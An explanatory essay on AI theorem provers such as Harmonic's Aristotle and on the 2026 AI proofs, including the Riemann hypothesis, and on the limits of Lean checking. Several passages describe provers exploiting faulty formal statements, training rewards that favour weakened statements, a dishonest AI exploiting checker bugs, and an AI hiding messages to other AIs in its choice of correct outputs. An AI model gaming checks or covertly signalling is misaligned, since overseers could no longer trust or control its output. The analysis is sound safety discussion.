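Lean's subtraction works this way by design. A Lean function has to return something for every input of the right type, so programmers choose a default for inputs that have no sensible answer. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example with a less familiar default. A textbook might define a number as the smallest n for which an equation has no solution. For the equation x + y = n, no such number exists, because x = n and y = 0 always solve it. But the Lean function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation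 that uses this function compiles, and Lean can then prove facts about the number it returns, even though no number meets the textbook's definition.

Ordinary mathematical notation leaves room for interpretation even when the source is correct. The course notes *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements* (Ma, 2026) list six possible readings of a single integral sign. A mathematician rarely has to say which one she means, but whoever writes the statement in Lean must choose one.

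### Wrong statements in practice

A test from March 2026 suggests that Aristotle makes such errors often. igorrivin (2026), in *From 67% to 97%*, gave it 823 problems from a classic collection by George Pólya and Gábor Szegő. Aristotle returned a complete proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formalizations had the right meaning. One problem was to prove that an object of any whole-number weight can be balanced in exactly one way using weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, placed in either pan. For example, an object of weight 5 balances when the 1 and 3 are in its pan and the 9 is in the other. Aristotle left out "exactly one" and proved only that there is always a way.

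The test's author was promoting his own formalization service, for which he reports 97.4%, and his post doesn't explain who judged the meanings. In two of his three examples, Aristotle had proved some supporting lemmas but never stated the main theorem, an omission that a reader of the file would notice much sooner than a missing "exactly one". The share of silently altered theorems may therefore be well below a third, though even a few percent would be too many for a product that guarantees right answers.

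Mathematicians who follow AI proofs have learned to ask first whether the formal statement captures the intended problem. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, told the Lean community about Aristotle's proof of Erdős Problem 124, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the Erdős problems should confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". Mindplex reports that Boris Alexeev believed his Lean version was faithful to the conjecture on Bloom's website, but Erdős himself had left out a condition. A formal statement can match its source word for word and still miss what its author meant. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom often had to work out the most sensible version of a problem before he could list it.

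The mathematician John Baez looked into Harmonic's claim that Aristotle had solved several open Erdős problems, and noted that on problem 480 it had "found a trivial proof by exploiting a formalization error". The proof was valid for the flawed Lean statement, so the kernel accepted it.

Users now often leave the translation to Aristotle as well. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) describes Aristotle's work on eight problems from a well-known collection of open questions about groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. The mathematicians chose the problems, and Aristotle formalized the definitions, wrote the formal statements, found the proofs and drafted the English version. Aristotle tended to give up on open problems, so the mathematician who wrote the prompts sometimes disguised one by reformulating it. Each reformulation is another step where the meaning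 can change, unless somebody also proves that the two formulations are equivalent.

### What Lean confirmed about the Navier–Stokes proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen write mainly about a different gap, between an English proof and the Lean proof that supposedly verifies it. Their largest example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced the proof on 8 September 2026, according to the notes to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). The company published an English paper and a Lean version that it said formalized the paper's results.

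Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the English and the Lean differ. One is an estimate about undoing a derivative, which limits how sharply the output can vary, given limits on the input. To control m derivatives of the output, the English paper requires control of m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean version requires m + 5. The Lean result is weaker because it needs a stronger assumption to reach the same conclusion.

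The extra derivative comes from how each proof sums infinitely many terms, one for each frequency k. In the English proof, the terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³. The frequencies form a two-dimensional grid, so three is the smallest whole power that gives a finite sum. The Lean proof uses a general lemma with a fourth power, so it needs one more derivative.

The other disagreement is about the effect of pressure. The English paper bounds it using only the size of a difference between two velocities. The Lean bound also uses how steeply that difference changes from place to place, and its proof is different. Bastounis and colleagues could not derive the English bound from the Lean one.

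They do not claim that OpenAI's English proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Neither mismatch weakens the final result, because Lean checked that whole chain using its own versions of the estimates. The harm would come if a mathematician later used the paper's m + 4 estimate elsewhere, believing that Lean had verified it.

A smaller experiment shows how this happens. Bastounis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, along with a wrong proof. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors.

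This matters for Aristotle because Harmonic promoted autoformalization as a way of "checking their work" for mathematicians and teachers who may not know Lean. If a student submits a faulty proof and Aristotle returns a valid one, she learns that the theorem is true but may wrongly think her own argument was sound. In the discussion that cod1r started about Erdős problem 728, the commenter who claimed to work for Harmonic called a successful translation "a strong vote of confidence that your English proof is solid". A successful translation is some evidence of that, since a sound proof is easier to follow than a broken one. But Aristotle also repairs broken proofs, as it did with ChatGPT's faulty rule in the paper on matching integers to multiples. This helps a researcher who wants the theorem but misleads one who wants to know whether her own proof works.

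### Why provers do well on badly stated problems

Faulty formal statements can inflate a prover's success count even if the prover has no tendency to exploit them. As an invented example, suppose somebody translates 1,000 problems and 100 of the translations are trivially true by mistake. A prover that solves all 100, and a fifth of the 900 sound ones, produces 280 proofs, of which 36% are worthless. If the problems are open research questions and the prover solves only 2% of the sound ones, it produces 118 proofs, of which 85% are worthless. The worthless share rises because real successes are rarer, even though the translations are no worse. This effect is general, and it is a good reason to check the statement of a supposedly solved open problem before anything else.

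Training can add to the problem. If a model is rewarded only for proofs that Lean accepts, a trivial proof of a botched statement earns as much reward as a hard proof of a sound one, and comes far more often. The risk is greater when the same model writes both the statement and the proof, because it can get the reward by weakening the statement. Bastounis and colleagues point to a similar problem when the statement is fixed and only the proof needs translating. A system that keeps revising until Lean accepts the proof has no incentive to preserve the original argument, and a strong incentive to replace it if it is wrong.

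Harmonic's filter for trivial proofs and its faithfulness judge give some protection during training, but the judge has nothing to compare against when the data contain no informal proof.

There is good evidence that provers exploit faulty statements, but little evidence that training teaches them to do it. Aristotle's result on problem 480 shows that its search will use an easy solution if the statement allows one. In the *LeanMarathon* test, agents running on GPT-5.5 substituted a dummy object for a theory they lacked. Neither case required a learned habit. Rivin's ranking suggests that ordinary translation errors are also enough to explain Aristotle's omission of "exactly one" in the weighing problem. General-purpose models make the same kind of mistake when they translate, and some did worse than Aristotle (Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 50.8%), while GPT-5.4 reached 85.2%. To separate the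 two explanations, Harmonic could train one copy of a prover on vetted statements and another on unvetted ones, then compare how often each exploits a planted flaw, but it has published no such experiment.

Experienced users still take the risk seriously. When Alexeev used Aristotle to formalize a proof for Erdős problem 367, he wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits", according to FeedBagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

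### Ways to check a statement

The most reliable remedy for a single theorem is to read its formal statement, which is usually manageable. The Lean statement of Erdős problem 728 takes about ten lines, and a reader can ignore the proof. But the reader has to know both Lean and the subject, including conventions such as the one for subtraction, and Harmonic's app was for people who often know neither. The work also grows quickly when somebody translates a whole book, because someone then has to read every definition and theorem statement.

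Aristotle routinely tries to disprove the statements it is given, which takes no human time and is how the false exercises in Tao's textbook were found. This catches statements that a translation has made false, but not `never_negative`, which is true as written. Other quick tests help with statements like that. Evaluating the expression at n = 2 gives 3, where the student would expect −1. A prover can also try to derive a contradiction from a theorem's assumptions, which would show that the theorem is only vacuously true. An assumption that the proof never uses is another warning, since the translation may have lost the part that needed it. Aristotle found an unnecessary assumption in two of Tao's exercises, though it was harmless in both.

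Two independent translations provide a stronger test if Lean can prove them equivalent. *Global Product Intersection Sets in Semigroups* (2026) includes a proof of this kind. The prompt did not define "asymptotically strictly decreasing", and Aristotle chose a stronger definition than the one in the paper that posed the problem. The final Lean code proves that both definitions lead to the same answer, so Aristotle's choice did no harm. This method can still fail if both translators make the same mistake, such as reading "whole number" as `Nat`.

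Bastounis and colleagues object that if the Lean is translated back into English for users who can't read code, somebody then has to check that translation, which is the same problem in reverse. An AI may well reproduce the student's original sentence from the name `never_negative`, whatever the code means.

AI judges can review far more statements than people can, but their record is mixed. In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations (definitions and theorems), and relied mainly on other AIs to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who wrote on the Lean community's forum that he could not find a single statement without a fatal error among the 56% of target statements Meta reported formalizing in one of the books. igorrivin credits his jump from 67% to 97% to several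 AI systems that compare their translations, though he was measuring his own product. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about their two Navier–Stokes estimates, and it described each mismatch correctly in under four minutes, but they had told it where to look. AI judges seem more useful for finding suspicious passages than for certifying that none remain.

A perfect judge is impossible in any case. Bastounis and colleagues show that no program can decide, for every definition like the "smallest n" one above, whether the number it describes exists. Their proof relies on a famous result that no general method can tell which equations have whole-number solutions. People have no general method for these definitions either. The proof rules out an AI that is right about every conceivable text, but gives no estimate of how often a good judge would err on ordinary mathematics.

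The remaining remedy is to write fewer new statements. If experts vet a definition once and put it in Mathlib, thousands of theorems can use it, and a reader has to check only the few lines that are new. The Riemann hypothesis was easy to handle because Mathlib already contained its statement. Many research questions are harder to state. In the discussion that Nguyễn started, Buzzard pointed out that the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, could not even be stated with Mathlib's existing definitions, because Mathlib had neither of the quantities that the conjecture equates. An error in a shared definition also changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it.

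### Harmonic's replies

People at Harmonic acknowledge the gap in technical discussions. The commenter in the thread about problem 728 wrote that a Lean proof leaves "no doubt", "assuming you have formalized the statement correctly". The Harmonic Team translated the Olympiad problems by hand, which suggests it did not fully trust its own autoformalization. Neither the app's press release nor Achim's guarantee included the condition that the formalization be correct.

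The company's later descriptions are more precise. Harmonic now promises "Every output backed by a machine-checked proof", which is a claim about proofs. Its reports to engineers list assumptions and unresolved properties, so customers can see which parts of the code still need other tests, a warning they would not get from a chatbot that always answers.

The product page, *Aristotle*, still goes too far in claiming that "a result never rests on the AI being right". The claim is fair for assertions an engineer writes in her own code, but if she describes a property in plain English, the result depends on the AI having understood her. Harmonic could mark such properties separately in its reports and show the theorem beside the engineer's sentence until she approves it.

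## What "mathematical superintelligence" means and whether it has arrived

Harmonic calls its goal "mathematical superintelligence" (MSI). In the autumn of 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic settled problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for generations, so those companies may already have reached Harmonic's goal. Whether they have depends on the definition, and the founders have described MSI in several ways.

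### A working definition

When Harmonic launched its product for C and Verilog, CNA gave the weakest description of MSI, explaining it as a reasoning-focused AI system that aims to reduce hallucinations and factual errors. A low error rate isn't enough to make a system superintelligent, since even a pocket calculator has one.

The founders usually mean something more ambitious. Tenev told Sequoia Capital in 2024 that Harmonic was engineering a system to work as Terence Tao does, by absorbing many papers, finding connections between them and building more complex theories. Achim set a higher bar, calling the Riemann hypothesis and the other Millennium problems "very human milestones" and expecting AI to move on to problems so hard that people have not yet thought of them. In February 2026 he told Cognitive Revolution that he had not yet seen "the spark of superintelligence", meaning a breakthrough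 idea that people can't comprehend.

Both founders expect people to keep a role in mathematics. Achim thinks mathematicians will choose the problems and interpret the results. Tenev says a human will always be involved, because humans posed the Riemann hypothesis. Both also want the AI's output to be in a formal language such as Lean.

These statements best fit a definition of MSI as an AI that settles clearly stated problems in most fields of mathematics better than the best human mathematicians, and writes its answers as proofs that a machine can check. Such an AI doesn't have to invent interesting problems or explain its proofs. Proving one spectacular theorem would not be enough, because the AI has to do well across mathematics.

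Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do almost any intellectual job about as well as a person. The Neuron, a newsletter, titled one segment of its interview with Achim "A Clearer Bar Than AGI". MSI is clearer in that Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, while people could disagree about whether a chatbot does a lawyer's job well. The phrases "most fields" and "the best human mathematicians" still leave some room for argument. An AI could also meet only one of the two standards, since it might do an accountant's work competently but fail at research mathematics, or prove deep theorems but be unable to plan a holiday.

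MSI is a much narrower goal than the word "superintelligence" suggests. On its own, the word means an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, including strategy and persuasion. Nathan Labenz, host of Cognitive Revolution, reminded the founders of an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, that a real superintelligence could work out all of physics from one still image. Achim replied that AI is not omniscient and that some questions need an experiment.

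### From mathematics to everything else

Harmonic wants to use MSI for more than proving theorems. Achim calls "mathematics is reasoning" one of the company's core theses. He describes mathematics as breaking an explanation into small logical steps that other people can verify, and he says solving a physics problem and doing one's taxes both work this way. On this view, an AI that mastered mathematics would have mastered reasoning in its purest form.

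But a lot of reasoning doesn't consist of such steps. A doctor with an unusual case has to judge which of several explanations is most likely, and can't deduce the answer. Labenz mentioned the AI models that predict how proteins fold, which use learned patterns instead of deduction and are far faster than physics simulations. Achim himself calls hallucinations "a key part of a reasoning system", because a model finds new ideas by making guesses, most of them wrong, and then uses deduction to check them.

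The founders next argue that mathematical skill carries over to other work. Tenev cites his own experience: he took perhaps one computer science course at Stanford, and five years later he found code and contracts easy compared with abstract algebra. Achim adds that people who are very good at mathematics tend to be good at science and engineering. Such people may have been quick learners before they studied any mathematics, though, and Tenev's success tells us little about algebra students who were less successful. Achim's evidence about AI is more relevant. He told Sequoia it was an "open secret" in the industry that training on code improves a model's scores on reasoning benchmarks. But he gave no figures, and those benchmarks are more like mathematics than like running a laboratory.

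Tenev also says that mathematics leads to physics and physics to engineering, and he lists flight, transistors and GPS among the inventions that came from physics. Achim points out that nineteenth-century geometry looked useless until Einstein needed it for relativity, as did number theory until people used it to secure the digital economy. These examples are real, but the founders picked them from a huge body of mathematics, and Achim concedes that only some of it will prove useful. Finding a use can also take a long time, about sixty years in the case of the geometry Einstein used. Physics also needs measurements, because some facts, such as the mass of the electron, can't be deduced from mathematics alone.

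The argument is stronger for software, because an AI that is good at proofs can verify a program directly once someone has written the specification.

Achim believes that mathematical AI can keep improving indefinitely because mathematics always has harder problems, whereas a program that learns Go by playing against itself eventually reaches the best possible strategy. But an endless supply of harder problems doesn't guarantee that a system will keep getting better at solving them. Achim acknowledges that Lean only checks whether a proof is correct, not whether the system is getting closer to one. If every attempt at a problem fails, the system has very little to learn from.

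Labenz asked how an AI trained inside today's mathematics could have an idea like Einstein's. Achim answered that Einstein could state his theory rigorously in the geometry of his day, and that any future theory built from logical deductions could be written in Lean or a similar language. This shows that Lean could express such a theory, but not how an AI would think of it.

Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, makes the boldest version of the argument in Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. He argues that AI's intellectual ability now exceeds what nearly every major human field requires, and that it lacks only domain knowledge, know-how and the like. But those may be the slow and expensive part, since a biologist's cells take weeks to grow however clever the biologist is.

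### The founders' forecasts

| When | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Harmonic wins the Olympiad, "Maybe 2024" (Tenev) | gold-medal-level score in July 2025, by Harmonic's count |
| 2024 | the chance that AI solves the next Millennium problem, or helps significantly, is above 43% (Tenev) | apparently right |
| 2024 | AI solves major open problems, perhaps a Millennium problem, in 5 to 10 years | apparently happened in about two |
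| by April 2026 | the first Millennium problem falls by 2027–2028 | apparently happened in 2026 |
| February 2026 | in about five years AI produces proofs of 5,000 pages (Tenev) | a draft of over 250,000 pages within nine months |
| February 2026 | by 2030, theories for everything that can be posed mathematically (Achim) | open |

The 43% figure came from the forecasting site Metaculus, and Tenev thought it was too low. The 2027–2028 forecast comes from the show notes of Summation with Auren Hoffman. "First" presumably means the first solved by AI, because Grigori Perelman had solved the Poincaré conjecture two decades earlier. The word "apparently" is used because the Clay Mathematics Institute has not accepted any of the AI solutions.

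Apart from the Olympiad date, the founders' mistaken predictions were too cautious. Few experts did better. As late as October 2026, according to The New Indian Express, Tao thought nobody should expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before 2050.

Achim's forecast for 2030 will be hard to judge. He imagines perhaps five theories that unify quantum mechanics with general relativity, and a wait for particle colliders powerful enough to test which is right. Physicists already have candidates, such as string theory and loop quantum gravity, which no experiment has confirmed. A fair test would require new theories that reproduce the known measurements and make different predictions. Proving theorems faster doesn't show that an AI can produce such theories.

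### The results of 2026

In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt rated the best AI as able to solve problems at about contest level. Alberto (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, describes how quickly that judgment became outdated. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture of Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In July GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, took about an hour to prove a 50-year-old conjecture about covering networks with loops. Ten days later Anthropic's Claude Fable produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra and estimated that finding all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its prices for Sol.

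Claude's first attempt at the Riemann hypothesis failed. The hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, which are the inputs at which the function equals zero. Each input is a complex number, so it has a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. Mathematicians knew that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero has a horizontal coordinate between 0 and 1. The hypothesis states that this coordinate is always exactly ½, and mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of these zeros. Anthropic reported in August that Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%.

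OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed in September. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* reports that roughly 10,000 AI agents produced it. Știrile ProTV's *Ipoteza Riemann, rezolvată?*, citing AFP, reports that it took under four days. The proof covers a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Claude solved a "harder" form in November.

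In October OpenAI released 722 maths manuscripts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). AFP counted 377 solved problems. One result was a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, according to CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol*. This "quasi-Riemann" hypothesis states only that the horizontal coordinate of the zeros is always below some fixed number less than 1.

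Alpöge and Claude worked on the full hypothesis from 6 October to 16 November, according to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*. They started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Whole numbers don't allow the calculus Stepanov relied on. Alpöge replaced it with a series of transformations and credits Claude with determining how many the proof needed, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The method also proves the generalized hypothesis, which large parts of number theory depend on.

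A few days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant had made in 1979. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes it as a simpler variant of P versus NP, the still-unsolved Millennium problem about whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Valiant's conjecture is about two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a ten-by-ten table, each has more than 3.6 million terms. The minus signs allow shortcuts that make determinants quick to compute. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

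### Who has checked what

| Result | Checks so far | Not settled |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem | mathematicians were still examining the proof on 1 October |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | Lean proofs for many of them | manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors, by OpenAI's own account |
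| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | the Lean and Mathlib communities, Michael Rubinstein and Andrew Sutherland | nobody understands the whole argument |
| Valiant's conjecture (Anthropic and OpenAI) | Lean, according to Quanta Magazine | what it implies for P versus NP |

The Riemann proof has had the most scrutiny. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked that Lean accepts the proof and that it proves the right statement. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the Lean check and found no errors. CzechCrunch reports that Sutherland, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also ran this check independently by compiling the code. None of them claims to have followed the argument from beginning to end.

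CzechCrunch adds that people had recently found that some of OpenAI's Lean proofs either did not match the intended problem or relied on non-standard assumptions. A Lean proof attached to a manuscript therefore deserves less trust than the Riemann proof until someone has checked its statement and assumptions in the same way.

The Clay Mathematics Institute will consider a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge has released only the Lean code and a four-page note, so the two-year wait may not have begun.

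### A proof that nobody understands

Alpöge doesn't fully understand the proof either. He wrote in a footnote that his account of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense". He held back the written version, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", because it was more than 250,000 pages long.

Several mathematicians objected to how Alpöge announced the result. Brian Conrad of Stanford told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal told Nature that the release was "garbled" and that Alpöge should have prepared a readable account first. Both remarks, collected by The Algorithmic Bridge, concern a mathematician's duty to explain his work, and neither man claimed that the theorem was false.

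Others doubted how much the proof was worth. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about why something is true and that the proof doesn't explain this at all. "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," Tao said, according to The New Indian Express. He compared the work to strip-mining, which takes the fruits and leaves the landscape barren. This view predates the proof. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a line from the mathematician William Thurston, that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

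The reply is that a theorem is useful even if nobody understands why it is true. Mathematicians have proved many results by assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and a verified proof of the hypothesis removes that condition from all of them. Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the hypothesis, told AFP the proof was the most important thing he had ever seen in mathematics. James Maynard, a Fields medalist like Tao, thinks it could rank among the greatest results in the field once people properly understand it.

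Understanding may also come later. In an Associated Press report quoted by Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that Lean is far stricter than he is, so a proof that Lean accepts will very probably satisfy him, "but I have to do the work". This has already happened on a small scale. After Claude's partial result in August, Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine confirmed it by a more intuitive route and then learned something new about how primes are distributed. But two mathematicians at Anthropic had condensed the August proof into a short note for experts, and condensing 250,000 pages will be much harder.

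Conrad and Granville have a fair complaint, because Alpöge took the credit for the theorem and left much of the work of understanding it to others. Still, he released code that other people could check within a day. If he had waited until he understood everything, he might have kept a correct theorem to himself for years.

### Whether it has arrived

The 2026 results meet most of the working definition. The AI systems settled problems in number theory, geometry, algebra, fluid dynamics and complexity theory that the best mathematicians had failed to settle. Lean has checked the most important of these results.

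The companies mostly announce their successes, however. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in August that his company had tried other major problems without success. GPT-6 Astra settled only two of the 68 open Erdős problems that Bloom selected. Neither fact shows that people are still better, since people had also failed to solve those problems. A proper comparison would give human experts and an AI the same new problems and the same amount of time.

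A person also helped with the largest result. Alpöge chose the approach, though he writes that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. Steven Strogatz of Cornell described the pair as "A very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". In 2024 Tenev predicted that mathematics would develop as chess did, with a long period in which people and AI work together before AI does better alone. The Riemann proof fits the period of working together, while the Navier–Stokes proof, which AI agents found in days, may belong to the period when AI does better alone.

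On the working definition, mathematical superintelligence has probably arrived for solving problems that people have already stated, at least when an expert guides the system. It is much less clear that it has arrived in the sense Achim used in February, of an idea that people can't comprehend. The Riemann proof is currently incomprehensible, but that may be because of its length. Alpöge describes it as combining two existing ideas with "an astounding amount" of mathematics. Tenev distinguishes mathematicians like Perelman, who occasionally produce something wholly original, from those who read everything and apply known tricks quickly, and he thought AI was already very good at the second kind of work. So far the proof looks like that kind of work on an enormous scale. Brown likewise said that Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics".

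### What the results mean for Harmonic

In February Tenev noted that Google DeepMind had returned from formal to informal proofs and that OpenAI had also chosen informal proofs. He argued that this couldn't last, because nobody would read a 5,000-page proof. Achim considered the debate settled in favour of formal mathematics. By November OpenAI and Anthropic were both publishing Lean proofs of their most important results, and people accepted the Riemann proof only because Lean could check it. This vindicates the founders' 2023 decision to bet on Lean.

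But Lean is free, and the larger laboratories seem to have used it differently. Aristotle searches for proofs inside Lean, one step at a time, whereas Alpöge describes working out ideas with Claude and then checking the full argument in Lean. His success supports using formal proof to check mathematics more than it supports using formal search to find it.

Harmonic also bet on specialization, and that bet looks much worse. When Pat Grady of Sequoia interviewed the founders in 2024, he described their contrarian belief that a model should be taught mathematics directly, instead of being left to develop the ability as it grows. The models that produced the 2026 results also write code and answer everyday questions. The founders had expected skill to spread from mathematics to other fields, but general-purpose systems became the best at mathematics first. Agents running on GPT-5.5 also beat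 Aristotle in the comparison on whole papers.

The results don't prove that specialization was a mistake, because the larger laboratories also train their models on mathematics and have vastly more money. Isolating the effect of specialization would require training a specialized system and a general one with the same computing budget, and no laboratory has published such a test at this scale. The reason for the results hardly matters to Harmonic's business, since customers can buy the better system either way.

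The larger laboratories have also taken over the job of translating arguments into Lean, which Aristotle did well. In January, GPT-5.2 Pro supplied the argument for Erdős problem 728 and Aristotle translated it. By November, Claude and OpenAI's models were producing both the arguments and the Lean proofs. By then Harmonic had turned to checking code, where it still has a product to sell.

Tenev wrote in late 2025 that mathematical superintelligence was "getting closer by the minute", according to Mindplex. Neither he nor Achim seems to have commented publicly on the Riemann proof by early December 2026. Achim had allowed that another company might get there first. In his forecast for 2030, he said that AI would be able to reason about anything it could ground in logical rules, "whether it's our model or others".

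## Formally verified reasoning as a route to trustworthy AI

In November 2026 people accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody fully understands, because Lean had checked it. Harmonic's founders think that this kind of check can make AI trustworthy well beyond mathematics. Their case, pieced together from interviews, has five steps:

1. Language models make claims that nobody has checked. Tenev told Cognitive Revolution that a calculator is reliable but can express very little, while ChatGPT and Claude are very expressive but sometimes need double-checking. He wants Aristotle to combine the two.
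2. A small program can check a proof, so people can trust the proof without trusting its author. In a Lean project anybody can contribute a proof, Achim said, and "if Lean accepts it, then it's right".
3. People can therefore safely accept checked output from an AI that is more capable than they are. Harmonic lets its models find proofs however they can, provided that Lean can check the result. Achim says this "solved the trustworthiness question upfront".
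4. People can state enough of what matters in a formal language. Achim draws the limit at "anything that's quantitative and logical in nature", and Tenev would go further.
5. Verified reasoning therefore makes AI trustworthy. Tenev hopes that Aristotle will one day run a spacecraft like HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "but a benevolent one that doesn't go crazy".

### Unchecked claims and a small checker

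AI companies test their models before releasing them, but testers can try only a sample of the possible questions, so they can find bad answers without being able to rule them out. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal for giving AI systems mathematical safety guarantees, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of detailed evaluation.

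The case for a small checker is also strong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, so people need to understand only the checker.

Tenev mentions two exceptions: a bug in Lean's kernel and a mistake in formalizing the statement. Kernel bugs become a greater risk as a proof's author becomes more capable. OpenAI models have found some of these bugs, and a dishonest AI with the same skill could exploit them instead of reporting them. People can ignore an author's intentions only if the author can't trick the checker into accepting a false proof.

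### Accepting output from an AI more capable than us

A checked theorem is true, but that doesn't guarantee that an AI's output is safe to accept, because a proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. Suppose a shop asks an AI for a program to sort its customer list, and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that returns an empty list meets this specification. If the shop adds that every customer must appear in the output, the program has to sort properly, but it could still take a week to run or send a copy of the list to a stranger.

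Human programmers routinely work from incomplete specifications. This rarely leads to disaster, because they share most of the unwritten assumptions. An AI that looks for the easiest way to meet the specification may share none of them. Dalrymple and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. A rough substitute for what people want may work well in ordinary conditions but fail badly when a powerful system optimizes for it. The specification therefore has to become more accurate as the AI becomes more capable, so the founders' argument is weakest for the highly capable systems it is meant to address.

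One good reply is to specify what a program may do, instead of trying to list everything it mustn't. A short rule can let the sorting program read one file, write another and do nothing else. That blocks every way of sending the list over a network, including ways nobody has thought of. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, argues similarly in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a safety specification doesn't have to describe everything people want, because it can just mark out the situations the system must avoid. Specifying what is allowed works well for a sorting program, but less well for a program that needs the internet to do its job.

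Output can also meet its specification and still carry a hidden message. Suppose a delivery company asks for any route under 500 kilometres, and 1,024 routes qualify. By choosing one of them, the AI can send 10 bits of information (2¹⁰ = 1,024), enough to encode two letters of the alphabet. A large program has so many acceptable versions that the choice could encode pages of text, such as instructions to another AI. Lean would accept any of these versions because they are all correct.

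Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is unique as well as correct. If the company asks for the shortest route and only one route is the shortest, the AI can either give that route or decline to answer, so its response conveys at most one bit. This limit applies to each question separately, so an AI that received a thousand questions could still send up to a thousand bits by choosing which ones to decline. More importantly, most useful work doesn't have a unique answer. Ammann suggests that engineers could instead cap how much information the choice of answer can carry, which is more practical but gives a weaker guarantee.

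Mathematics does well on this test. A theorem has endless valid proofs, but someone who only wants to know whether it is true can discard the proof unread once Lean has checked it. Reading the proof and its English comments, as Harmonic encourages people to do, removes this protection against hidden messages. There is no evidence that Aristotle hides messages, but the possibility matters because the founders want their argument to cover AI far more capable than Aristotle.

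A correct result can also be dangerous. A fast method for factoring large numbers, with a proof that it works, would be a major mathematical advance, but it would break much of the encryption that protects the internet. Aristotle's counterexamples to security properties would also help attackers. People can believe a checked result from a superhuman AI, but they still have to decide whether to run, publish or act on it.

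### What people can state formally

Achim told Cognitive Revolution that users were checking whether two inputs to a cryptographic routine could ever give the same output, and whether any sequence of inputs could make an autopilot unstable. These examples are well chosen because engineers already have exact definitions of both properties.

Google DeepMind took on a larger task of this kind when it spent four weeks using its AlphaProof Code system to verify key cryptographic guarantees of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. The researchers found no new flaws in the parts they verified, and the system correctly identified known flaws in old versions. Earlier formal work by the Signal Foundation helped them go faster. They did not verify the whole app, and a proof about the protocol cannot prevent breaches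 outside it, such as someone reading a message over the user's shoulder.

Facts about the physical world are harder to verify formally. Tenev wanted to know when he could next see a total solar eclipse within 50 miles of Palo Alto, and he expects a model that reasons from first principles to be much better at such questions. Lean could check the calculation, but not the positions of the Sun and Moon used in it, which come from observation. The answer would be trustworthy mainly because astronomers have measured those positions very well.

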